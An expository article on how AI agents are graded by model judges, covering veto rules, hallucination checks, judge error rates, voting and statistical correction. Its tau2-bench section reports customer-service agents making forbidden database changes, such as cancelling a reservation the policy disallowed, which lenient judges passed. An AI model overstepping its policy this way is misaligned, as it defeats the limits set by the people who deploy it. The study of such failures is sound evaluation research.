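The case for a veto is stronger when later work depends on the error. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses fatal gates in 11 long professional projects, divided into 150 subtasks, where agents build on their own earlier files. In a company refinancing, for example, the agent's due-diligence findings inform the financing terms, which go into a financial model. An early mistake can therefore spread through the package, leaving several files that are consistent with each other but all wrong. All seven systems tested scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than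 on the subtasks.

### What zero-scored work gets right

KWBench also provides evidence of how often a weighted sum can hide a failed mandatory criterion. Maloo tested 16 models from ten organisations and published the results in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks, or 27.9%. GPT-5.4 followed with 21.1%, and the average for the top eight models was 17.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Maloo ran each model three times and kept the best run. The developers have since replaced these models.

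The submissions that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria. On the tasks where each scored zero, Opus 4.6 met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria and GPT-5.4 met 55%. The models extracted the right data and wrote professional documents, but the documents addressed the wrong problem.

Without vetoes, a submission that fails a mandatory criterion can outscore one that meets them all. Suppose the 0.40 for the mandatory tier were divided equally among its five criteria. A submission that met four of them and half of everything else would score 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62, while one that met all five and a quarter of the rest would score 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. The first would rank higher even though the criterion it missed might be the one that matters most.

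Maloo also argues that the vetoes identify real failures rather than noise, because submissions that pass have similar average scores whichever model wrote them, from about 77% to 84% for the top eight models. This is weak evidence, because a judge that vetoed submissions at random would not change the average score of the rest, so the averages could be just as similar. Having human experts check a sample of vetoes would be a better test. Maloo acknowledges that KWBench relies on one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and has neither a human baseline nor a formal measure of the judge's reliability.

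### The hallucination check in Harvey LAB-AA

A veto on invented content needs a judge that reads the source files and looks for errors on its own. Artificial Analysis added such a check to Harvey LAB-AA, its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, which has 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas.

The original version had no such check. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, the leading model, met 93.6% of the criteria but met all of them on only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models completed no task to that standard.

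Harvey then ran preference studies in which legal experts compared responses. When both responses were otherwise comprehensive, hallucinations were a main factor in the experts' choice. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey on version 1.1 and made the Hallucination-Gated All-Pass Rate its headline measure. It describes the change as a move away from the share of criteria met, although its July article had already used the all-pass rate as the main result.

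The check looks for three kinds of error: statements that contradict the source documents, content attributed to a document that doesn't contain it, and specific claims about the case with no basis anywhere in the files. It works as follows:

1. A judge called the lister reads the submission and the source documents. It lists statements that may be false and quotes the evidence.
2. A second judge, the skeptic, examines each item against the same documents. It can uphold the item, dismiss it or merge it with another, and it grades the severity again.
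3. If the skeptic upholds at least one material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero. Minor hallucinations don't affect the score.

The skeptic makes false alarms less likely, but it can't recover anything the lister missed. The check also excludes citations to cases and statutes, so an invented court decision would not trigger the veto.

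Separately, three judges grade the submission against the rubric. If k of them find that it meets every criterion, then

task score = 0 if there is a material hallucination, and k/3 otherwise

In early December 2026, the results page, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, included these scores:

| Model | Criteria met | All criteria met, after the veto | Material hallucinations per task |
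|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 95.5% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 90.6% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it ranked tenth. GPT-6 Astra's share was 5.4 percentage points lower, yet its final score was almost the same, probably because it hallucinated far less.

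The drop from the second column to the third reflects both the all-pass requirement and the veto. The results page doesn't give an all-pass rate without the veto, but the number of hallucinations puts an upper limit on it. Each vetoed task must contain at least one material hallucination, so with an average of 0.06 per task, the veto can affect at most about 6% of tasks. Without the veto, the all-pass rate would be at most about 21% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 24% for Astra for Law, so most of their drop comes from the all-pass requirement. For Muse Spark, the average gives no useful limit, because its hallucinations could be spread over nearly every task or concentrated in a minority of them.

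### How judge errors add up

With a veto or an all-pass rule, one wrong verdict can cost everything, and a long rubric gives the judge many chances to make one. If the judge wrongly fails each truly met criterion with probability e, and the errors are independent, perfect work on a rubric of K criteria passes with probability

(1 − e)^K

The rubrics in Harvey LAB-AA have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. With 55 criteria, perfect work passes 57.5% of the time if the error rate is 1% per criterion, and 33% of the time if it is 2%. At a 1% error rate, perfect work passes 64% of the time with 44 criteria and 40% of the time with 90.

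These error rates are not especially pessimistic. Liu and colleagues compared a judge with experts on 478 rubric decisions in DeliverBench and found 32 disagreements, or 6.7%. All the decisions concerned one system's work on three projects. The judge may have been too lenient in some of the disagreements, but if even a third were wrongful failures, they would make up more than 2% of all decisions.

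Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge may misread the same ambiguous phrase in several criteria or struggle with one badly formatted file. When errors cluster like this, fewer submissions fail because of them. With an error rate of 1% on each of 55 criteria, the share of perfect work that passes could be anywhere from 45%, if no two errors ever fell on the same submission, to 99%, if they always occurred together. Failures in Harvey LAB-AA seem to cluster. If Astra for Law had a 94.4% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria independently, it would meet all of them on about 4% of tasks, but its actual rate is at least 20.8%.

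Averaging the three judges' scores doesn't solve the problem, because each judge must still pass the work on every criterion. If each judge independently errs on 2% of criteria, the expected score for perfect work is 33% with one judge or three. Taking a majority vote on each criterion first would help much more. Two of the three judges would then have to make the same mistake, which would happen on about 0.12% of criteria, and perfect work would pass 94% of the time. But this assumes that the judges err independently, and models may well err on the same criteria.

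A short list of vetoes is less likely to reject good work by mistake than a long rubric in which every criterion must pass. With five mandatory criteria, as in KWBench, and an error rate of 2% on each, the judge would wrongly veto about 10% of the submissions that should pass. Maloo also tells the judge to pass a criterion if the response addresses its substance, even imperfectly. This should reduce wrongful vetoes, but it probably lets more bad work through.

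Rare violations create a different problem. Suppose 5% of runs contain a violation, and a judge catches 80% of violations but also flags 5% of clean runs. Out of 2,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Judge vetoes | Judge does not veto | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 175 vetoes, or 46%, are right. In general, if p is the share of runs with a violation, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of clean runs that it flags,

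share of vetoes that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

As agents improve, p falls, and so does the share of vetoes that are correct. If only 1% of runs contained a violation, 14% of vetoes would be correct. The wrong vetoes would have a modest effect on an agent's average score, since the judge would still wrongly veto only one clean run in twenty. But anyone reading the vetoed runs to learn what the agent does wrong would mostly be reading runs that the judge had vetoed by mistake.

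The hallucination check in Harvey LAB-AA seems to raise fewer false alarms than this imaginary judge. It upheld 0.03 material hallucinations per task for GPT-6 Astra, so even if all of them were false alarms, it wrongly vetoed at most about 3% of that model's submissions. The figure doesn't measure how many real hallucinations the check missed.

### Keeping the information that a veto discards

A common objection to vetoes is that they discard information. A memo with one serious error and an empty file both score zero, though a lawyer could correct the memo in ten minutes. Vetoes also make agents harder to tell apart. On 107 of KWBench's 223 tasks, all 16 models failed, so nearly half the benchmark contributed nothing to the ranking. In Harvey LAB-AA, a score of 15% has a standard error of up to 3.3 points from the choice of tasks alone, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort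 (15.0%) and at high effort (13.3%) may be due to chance.

Near-pass rates recover part of this information. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a submission to Harvey LAB-AA misses at most one criterion, and at most two, while keeping the veto on hallucinations. It counts missed criteria instead of using a percentage because the rubrics differ in length. Allowing 5% of criteria to fail would permit two misses on the shortest rubric and four on the longest. However, a near-pass rate counts every missed criterion equally. A memo that overlooks only the largest customer's right to cancel would be a near pass, which defeats the purpose of Harvey's strict rule.

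Partial credit with a cap preserves more information about how models differ. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the four lowest-scoring models completely solved 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail score would put them almost level. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. The cap prevents a change that lacks an essential property from scoring well. But someone has to choose the cap, and a submission with a fatal error can still earn credit. With a cap of 0.60, an agent that made a fatal error in every submission could average 60%.

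A second review addresses wrongful vetoes rather than lost detail. Suppose a reviewer looked at the 175 vetoes in the example above, upheld 90% of the correct ones and dismissed 80% of the false ones. That would leave 72 correct vetoes and 19 false ones, so 79% would be right instead of 46%. However, 28 violations would escape instead of 20, and the review would add work. The reviewer also needs new evidence or a different way of judging, because a second judge with the same blind spots would uphold many of the same mistakes.

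Programmatic checks avoid the randomness of a judge, and developers can test them before any agent runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues release a task only if their grader gives full marks to the author's reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that only adds comments. For 35 tasks, they also tested directly for wrongful failures by writing alternative valid solutions that the grader has to accept. For 30 tasks, they wrote cheating solutions that it has to reject.

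Programs can only enforce conditions that someone can state exactly, so a program can check whether an agent changed a file but not whether a memo misleads its reader. Exact conditions can also be unrelated to the quality of the work. Harvey LAB-AA requires the exact filename given in the instructions, so if a task asks for "coc-analysis-report.docx" and the agent saves a flawless report as "coc_analysis_report.docx", the report counts as missing.

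## How often judges apply a rubric correctly

How much a judge's errors distort a score depends on how many there are and whether they raise or lower it. Repeatability, meaning whether a judge gives the same verdict twice on the same work, is easy to measure. But a useless judge that passed everything would be perfectly repeatable. Measuring accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, requires people to grade the same work.

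Two rates separate the kinds of error:

sensitivity = truly met criteria that the judge passes / all truly met criteria

specificity = truly unmet criteria that the judge fails / all truly unmet criteria

In the earlier example of a lawyer and a judge who agreed on 84 of 100 verdicts, the judge passed 82 of the 90 criteria that the lawyer passed and failed 2 of the 10 that the lawyer failed. If the lawyer was always right, the judge's sensitivity was 91% and its specificity was 20%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 56%, compared with the 50% expected from passing everything or tossing a coin.

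### Long reports and coding transcripts

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of judges. Each of its 2,458 instances contains an agent's output, one criterion and a human judgment of whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 instances, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and transcripts of coding agents in the other 843, averaging 49,400 tokens.

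The researchers took the criteria from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% that they found ambiguous or impossible to verify. Two groups of annotators labelled every instance independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

Agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria, so a judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain. These are the scores, in percent, for nine of the 18 judges and for the human annotators:

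| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

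The best judges come close to the human annotators, even though the scoring method favours the humans. Where the two groups of annotators agreed, their answer counted as correct, so they could lose points only where they disagreed, while the judges could lose points on any answer.

Most judges did worse on coding transcripts, where the evidence for one criterion may be scattered across dozens of tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. The type of criterion also matters. On these transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on planning criteria but 72.1% on tool-use criteria.

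Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence as full compliance. For example, a user asks an agent for a secret key, and the agent refuses but quotes the confidential instruction that forbids sharing it. The criterion requires the agent to keep its instructions hidden, but the judge passes the agent because it refused to share the key. In the other, the judge adds a requirement to the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a filter for copied code because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

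Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly lenient on both coding transcripts and research reports, but the strictness of two other leading judges depended on what they were grading. GPT-5.4 was strict on the transcripts, where it often treated optional steps as required, but more permissive on the reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A law firm that chose a judge for its strictness on code could therefore find it lenient on memos.

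### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues then tested common ways of running a judge, using six models and a fifth of the instances. On coding transcripts, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. A prompt that accepted equivalent wording lowered it for five of the six models, by up to 8.1 points. On research reports, no change exceeded 4 points.

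The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. The evidence for this is mixed, because Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding. The sample is also small, since a fifth of the coding instances is about 170, of which perhaps 30 are unmet criteria. About three of these would be in the planning category, and a different verdict on one would move a judge's overall score by about 4 points. The results are a good reason to test a prompt with the judge that will use it, but not to prefer one wording in general.

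Batching, or putting several criteria into one call, had a larger effect. With four or five coding criteria per call, every judge's score fell, often by more than 10 points. GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five criteria, which would take it from 81% on the full benchmark to about the level of a coin toss. On research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the same choice on shorter work, such as exam answers, essays and chatbot replies. In September 2026, three inexpensive judges gave 5,003 verdicts each, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in one call. The work came from nine sets with human labels, so there were 27 comparisons of the two methods. Accuracy differed significantly in four comparisons and was within five points in 16. The other seven were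 inconclusive. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded learners' essays about 6 points more accurately with the whole rubric, but each was about 5 points less accurate with it on one other set.

Judging criteria one at a time took 4.9 times as many calls as batching them but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because the judge has to reason about and explain every verdict either way. For two of the judges, providers also charged less for the instructions repeated at the start of each call.

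These results fit RAND's finding that a single call with the whole rubric usually did best on fairly short work. A single call is a sensible default for a chat reply or an essay. Separate calls look much safer for a coding transcript fifty times as long as a short essay, though the estimate of how much they help comes from Peng and colleagues' small sample.

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helped a little. On coding transcripts, three votes raised the six judges' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and more than five votes added little. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points.

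Voting helps only when the judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If p is the probability that one call gives the right verdict, and the calls are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each call to a judge is independently correct with probability p, the majority verdict of three calls is correct with probability 0.90 when p = 0.8, but only 0.22 when p = 0.3. Voting therefore makes a wrong verdict more likely when the judge is usually wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single call was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote of five calls was right 4.4% of the time. The model's overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

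### Different judges, similar mistakes

Using judges from different developers would help more, provided they made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, these figures are still higher than chance would produce, since two independent judges that were each wrong on 8% of criteria would overlap by about 4%.

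Rao and Callison-Burch wanted judges that might make different mistakes, so they compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the three language-model judges. A decision model reads the work and the rubric and returns a probability for each permitted answer, but writes no reasoning or explanation.

Jev gave all 5,003 verdicts in 29 seconds for about 6 cents. The language models, judging one criterion at a time, cost between $1.84 and $20.59 and took between 14 minutes and an hour and three quarters. In 27 comparisons of accuracy with the language models, Jev did significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. Another eight were within five points, and 11 were inconclusive. The Decider did better in eight and worse in five. On students' chemistry answers, which call for yes-or-no verdicts, Jev was right 81.0% of the time, the Decider 80.3%, and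 the language models 76.1% to 79.2%.

All the judges could be far from the human label on graded scales. On learners' essays rated on five levels, Jev matched the human label 13% of the time, and the best of the three language models matched it 30% of the time. The Decider reached 47% with the same question format, while a human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time. The judges other than the Decider rarely awarded the top two levels, which made up more than a third of the human labels. Nearly half of those labels depended on rounding up an average that fell halfway between two levels, which explains part of the gap.

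The Decider also gave identical verdicts and probabilities when it judged the same 106 pieces of work again minutes later. In a separate check, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items. Despite its consistency, the Decider got a fifth of the chemistry verdicts wrong.

The judges often made the same errors despite their different designs. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of the seven sets with graded scales. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. About half would have matched if the errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, 87% matched, compared with an expected 48%. The human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of Jev's items, so some of the "mistakes" may be contested labels.

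This limits what a second judge can fix. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and passed the rest to a language model. It often matched the best language-model judge at less than half the cost. But with the inexpensive judges as backup, it beat the best single judge's accuracy by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the confidence threshold to suit the test data.

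### Forbidden writes in polite conversations

A judge can also be highly repeatable because it passes nearly everything. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this on tau2-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agents can change a database, but a written policy limits the changes they may make. Im had two agents attempt 90 tasks three times under each of four conditions, which produced 2,160 conversations, or episodes.

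The benchmark's own scoring, called native scoring, compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. Im also asked GPT-4.1 mini to judge each episode from its transcript, without the key or the policy. When it judged an episode twice, its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. The four counts follow from the figures that Im reports:

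| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring: pass | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Native scoring: fail | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

If native scoring is taken as correct, the judge passed 98.5% of successful episodes (its sensitivity) but failed only 7.7% of unsuccessful ones (its specificity). Passing every episode would have given 53.4% agreement, only slightly below the judge's. The judge's high pass rate also explains much of its repeatability, because two graders who each passed 95.6% of episodes at random would agree 91.6% of the time.

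Native scoring makes mistakes too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand. On whether the agent had handled the request correctly, native scoring agreed with their labels 82% of the time and the judge 58%. A rule that always answered "yes" would have agreed 57% of the time. (These percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.)

In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. In one typical case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 episodes, though a veto on forbidden changes should have made each one fail.

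The transcript showed the writes, since it included the agent's tool calls. But it also showed a customer getting what they asked for, which looks like good service to a reader who doesn't know the agent should have refused. The judge's prompt also described what the customer wanted, which may have encouraged the judge to check whether the customer was satisfied.

Missing information was only part of the problem. Im had cut long transcripts for the main test, so he repeated it on the 120 episodes with full transcripts, with and without the policy, and with two stronger judges:

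| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy made almost no difference to the two older judges. It made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right.

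The simple rule in the table doesn't call a model. It fails an episode if the agent wrote to the database when the task called for no write, or didn't write when the task called for one. Its perfect record on the 11 forbidden writes is largely true by definition, because the rule uses the same answer key that Im used to identify them. Im counted an episode if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the key expected no write.

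The rule also doesn't check whether a permitted write was correct. The annotators found 53 episodes with a wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule caught only 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to write something but wrote the wrong thing or wrote at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. Still, the rule requires few resources and works wherever someone can say in advance which requests should lead to a write.

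Eleven cases are enough to show a serious weakness but not to measure it precisely. If the cases were independent, a judge that passed all 11 would have a true miss rate between about 72% and 100%, with 95% confidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, which passed 6, the range is about 23% to 83%. The real uncertainty is greater, because each task appears 24 times in the full set and several of the 11 cases may come from the same few tasks. All the judges came from one developer, and the two annotators worked for the same company.

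### Judges that open files and run tools

A judge that only reads the code of a web page may not notice that a "Save" button does nothing when clicked. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge does better if it operates the page.

One study collected 654 pairs of web pages that models had written for the same request, and experts chose the better page in each pair or declared a tie. Plain language models then compared the pages using their code and, where possible, screenshots. The best of these models, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for human graders.

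The interactive judge had a planner that set tests, an agent that clicked through the page, and a summariser that turned the results into a verdict. It graded each page separately and agreed with the experts on 60.6% of pairs, compared with 63.9% for the best plain model grading the same way. The planner sometimes set tests that were too vague or too specific, the clicking agent got lost or misread what had happened, and mistakes at each stage carried over to the next.

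A second test with 502 cases shows more clearly what interaction changes. The judge had to say whether a particular feature of a page worked. Li and colleagues report sensitivity and accuracy, along with precision, the share of passed features that really worked. Specificity follows from these three figures:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 90% | about 57% | 75.1% |
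| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 70% | about 81% | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 accepted code that looked right but didn't work. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that controls a computer through its screen, did this less often, but it marked working features as failures when it couldn't operate them. Their overall accuracy was the same, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm.

Li and colleagues also combined the two approaches by passing an interactive feature if either judge passed it, which raised agreement with the experts by only 1.2 to 1.3 points. This rule corrects the error when only one judge wrongly fails a feature, but it accepts every feature that either judge wrongly passes. Requiring both judges to pass a feature would do the opposite and might suit a veto better. The judges were 2025 models, and agents now operate software much better, so the interactive judge's low sensitivity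 is probably out of date.

More recent evidence still favours direct checks where someone can write them. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two graders on 120 tasks in desktop software. A model judge read the agent's record of its actions, picked out the important steps, and could call up more screenshots. It matched the human verdict on 95 tasks, while a program that inspected the final state of the software matched it on 113. On individual checklist items, the judge was right 92.2% of the time and the program 97.3%. This gap was much smaller because one wrong item could make the verdict on a whole task wrong. The judge did especially badly on work in a terminal, where a screenshot shows only the last part of a long output.

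Cutting evidence short can also make a judge too strict. In some of Im's episodes, a model checked each proposed write before the agent could carry it out. The checker received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the line that confirmed an order's status began at character 950, so the checker didn't see it and rejected a valid change to the order five times.

Developers can reduce such problems by deciding in advance what evidence each criterion needs. *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses 11 dimensions to grade software that coding agents write. The judge can assess seven from the source code. For the other four, such as whether the program runs and how its interface responds, separate agents first run the software and collect evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges with a wider range of tools, including unit tests, programs that scan code for faults, and web browsers.

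You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage. But those benchmarks mainly measure agreement with human preferences, so a judge that finds better evidence may not score much higher.

Tools also make judging more expensive, because a judge usually rereads everything so far before each step. A judge that took ten steps over an average-length RuVerBench coding transcript would process about half a million tokens instead of 49,400, although providers often charge less for repeated text. Stronger judges also cost more. Re-judging the 120 episodes cost Im $0.64 with GPT-4.1 mini and $6.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

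### Correcting a score with human labels

Nobody needs a perfect judge to estimate an agent's average score. It is enough to know how often the judge errs in each direction. If θ is the true share of criteria that an agent meets, the judge passes

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts the met criteria that the judge rightly passes, and the second counts the unmet ones that it wrongly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

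true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a human-labelled sample.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and it passes 62% of agent A's criteria and 48% of agent B's. A's true pass rate is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60%, and B's is (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 40%. The true gap is 20 points, but the observed gap is only 14. A judge with the same error rates for both agents shrinks the gap between them, here to 70% of its true size.

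The correction adds uncertainty. If humans had labelled 50 met and 50 unmet criteria to estimate the judge's error rates, A's corrected score of 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points from that sample alone. The gap between A and B would have a standard error of only about 2 points from that sample, because an error in the estimated rates moves both scores in the same direction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this problem gets worse as the judge gets weaker. The denominator of the formula approaches zero as the judge gets closer to guessing, so no correction can produce a reliable score for a judge that passes almost everything. For Im's first judge, the denominator would be about 0.06, and an error of one point in the observed rate would shift the corrected score by 16 points.

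Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more directly. The judge grades a large sample of an agent's work, and humans grade a small random part of it. The small sample shows how far the judge's average is from the human one, and that difference corrects the large sample:

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (human rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

If the judge passes 62% of 2,000 criteria, that rate can be corrected using 200 of them that humans also labeled. On those 200, the judge passes 64% and the humans pass 61%, so the judge's rate is 3 points too high and the estimate for all 2,000 is 62 − 3 = 59%. The human labels remove the judge's bias, and the judge's many verdicts reduce the noise from having only 200 human labels. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly, and uses the human labels alone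 when the verdicts don't predict them at all. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which models to compare next.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula is convenient because one labelled sample can serve many agents, but this works only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Suppose B writes so fluently that the judge's specificity on its work is 0.60 instead of 0.80. Or suppose the developer updates the judge, and the new version is stricter, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. Someone who keeps using the old values would get these results:

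| Case | True rate | Observed rate | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, error rates as measured | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Agent B, error rates as measured | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| Agent B, judge more easily fooled by its work | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| Agent A, after the judge's update | 60% | 53% | 47% |

In the third case, B seems almost as good as A. In the fourth, A seems to have become much worse, although only the judge has changed. Favouritism towards particular models would cause the same problem as B's fluency.

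Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates on a labelled sample also apply to other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a labelled sample, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the study used these values to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled sample contained no pairs of two human-written comments, but the study applied the same error rates to such pairs, an assumption it describes as plausible but untested.

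Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem of differing agents if humans label a sample of each agent's work, which costs more. After the judge is updated, the human labels remain valid, so the judge only has to grade the same work again. Using a dated version of the judge would prevent unnoticed changes. Rao and Callison-Burch ran most of their judges under undated model names and warn that an update could explain part of the difference between runs eight days apart.

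Both methods correct averages rather than individual verdicts. They can show that an agent truly meets 60% of its criteria, but not which ones, so they can't reverse a judge's mistaken veto of a memo. To correct an all-pass rate, humans would have to label every criterion in each submission they check, rather than criteria scattered across submissions.

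## Comparing two agents' work side by side

A judge that compares two submissions doesn't need a rubric, so it can respond to strengths and faults that nobody foresaw. But the verdict on a submission also depends on the one it's compared with, so someone has to decide which agents to compare.

### One comparison from start to finish

GDPval-AA v2.1 compares agents on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, taken from a data set by OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows one of them, in which a touring band needs a one-page plan of its stage with every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker in the right place. A comparison works as follows:

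1. Artificial Analysis takes two agents' submissions for the same task, removes the agents' names and randomly labels the submissions A and B.
2. Software converts documents, spreadsheets and slides into both text and images, and unpacks any zip archives.
3. One of three judges from different developers gets the comparison. If the task contains audio or video, it always goes to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process both directly.
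4. The judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, and decides which submission responds better. A tie counts as half a win for each agent.

The images matter for tasks like the stage plan, where the labels could all be correct while a speaker is on the wrong side of the drummer. The reference files matter for work like the Larkfield memos, where memos A and B give different figures for net debt. A judge that sees both memos can detect that at least one figure is wrong and look up the correct one, while a judge that grades memo A alone may have no reason to check.

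"Better" can also mean several things, so for AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis has judges compare depth of analysis and quality of presentation separately. In principle, memo B could then win on presentation because of its crisp summary without also winning on analysis.

### When the two orders disagree

Judges often favour a submission because of its place in the prompt. Assigning labels at random keeps this bias from favouring any one agent on average, but a single verdict may still depend on the order. The alternative is to run each comparison twice, swapping the submissions the second time, which doubles the number of judge calls.

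*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) distinguishes four possible results: the same winner in both orders, opposite winners, a tie in only one order, and a tie in both. The usual rules differ on the second and third:

- A strict rule gives a win only if both orders agree and otherwise records a tie. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) treats inconsistent comparisons this way.
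- An averaging rule takes the strength of each preference into account. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), each verdict is a number from −2 to 2, and the sign of the average decides the winner.

Suppose a judge finds memo A much better when it comes first (+2) but memo B slightly better when the order is reversed (−1). The average is +0.5, so memo A wins under the averaging rule, but the two memos tie under the strict rule.

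The strict rule can leave few winners. In one set-up of the summary study, where judges could also declare a tie, only 8.9% to 29.2% of pairs had the same winner in both orders. The reason for a tie is also unclear under this rule, because a judge that always chose the first submission would produce only ties, and so would one that found every pair equally good.

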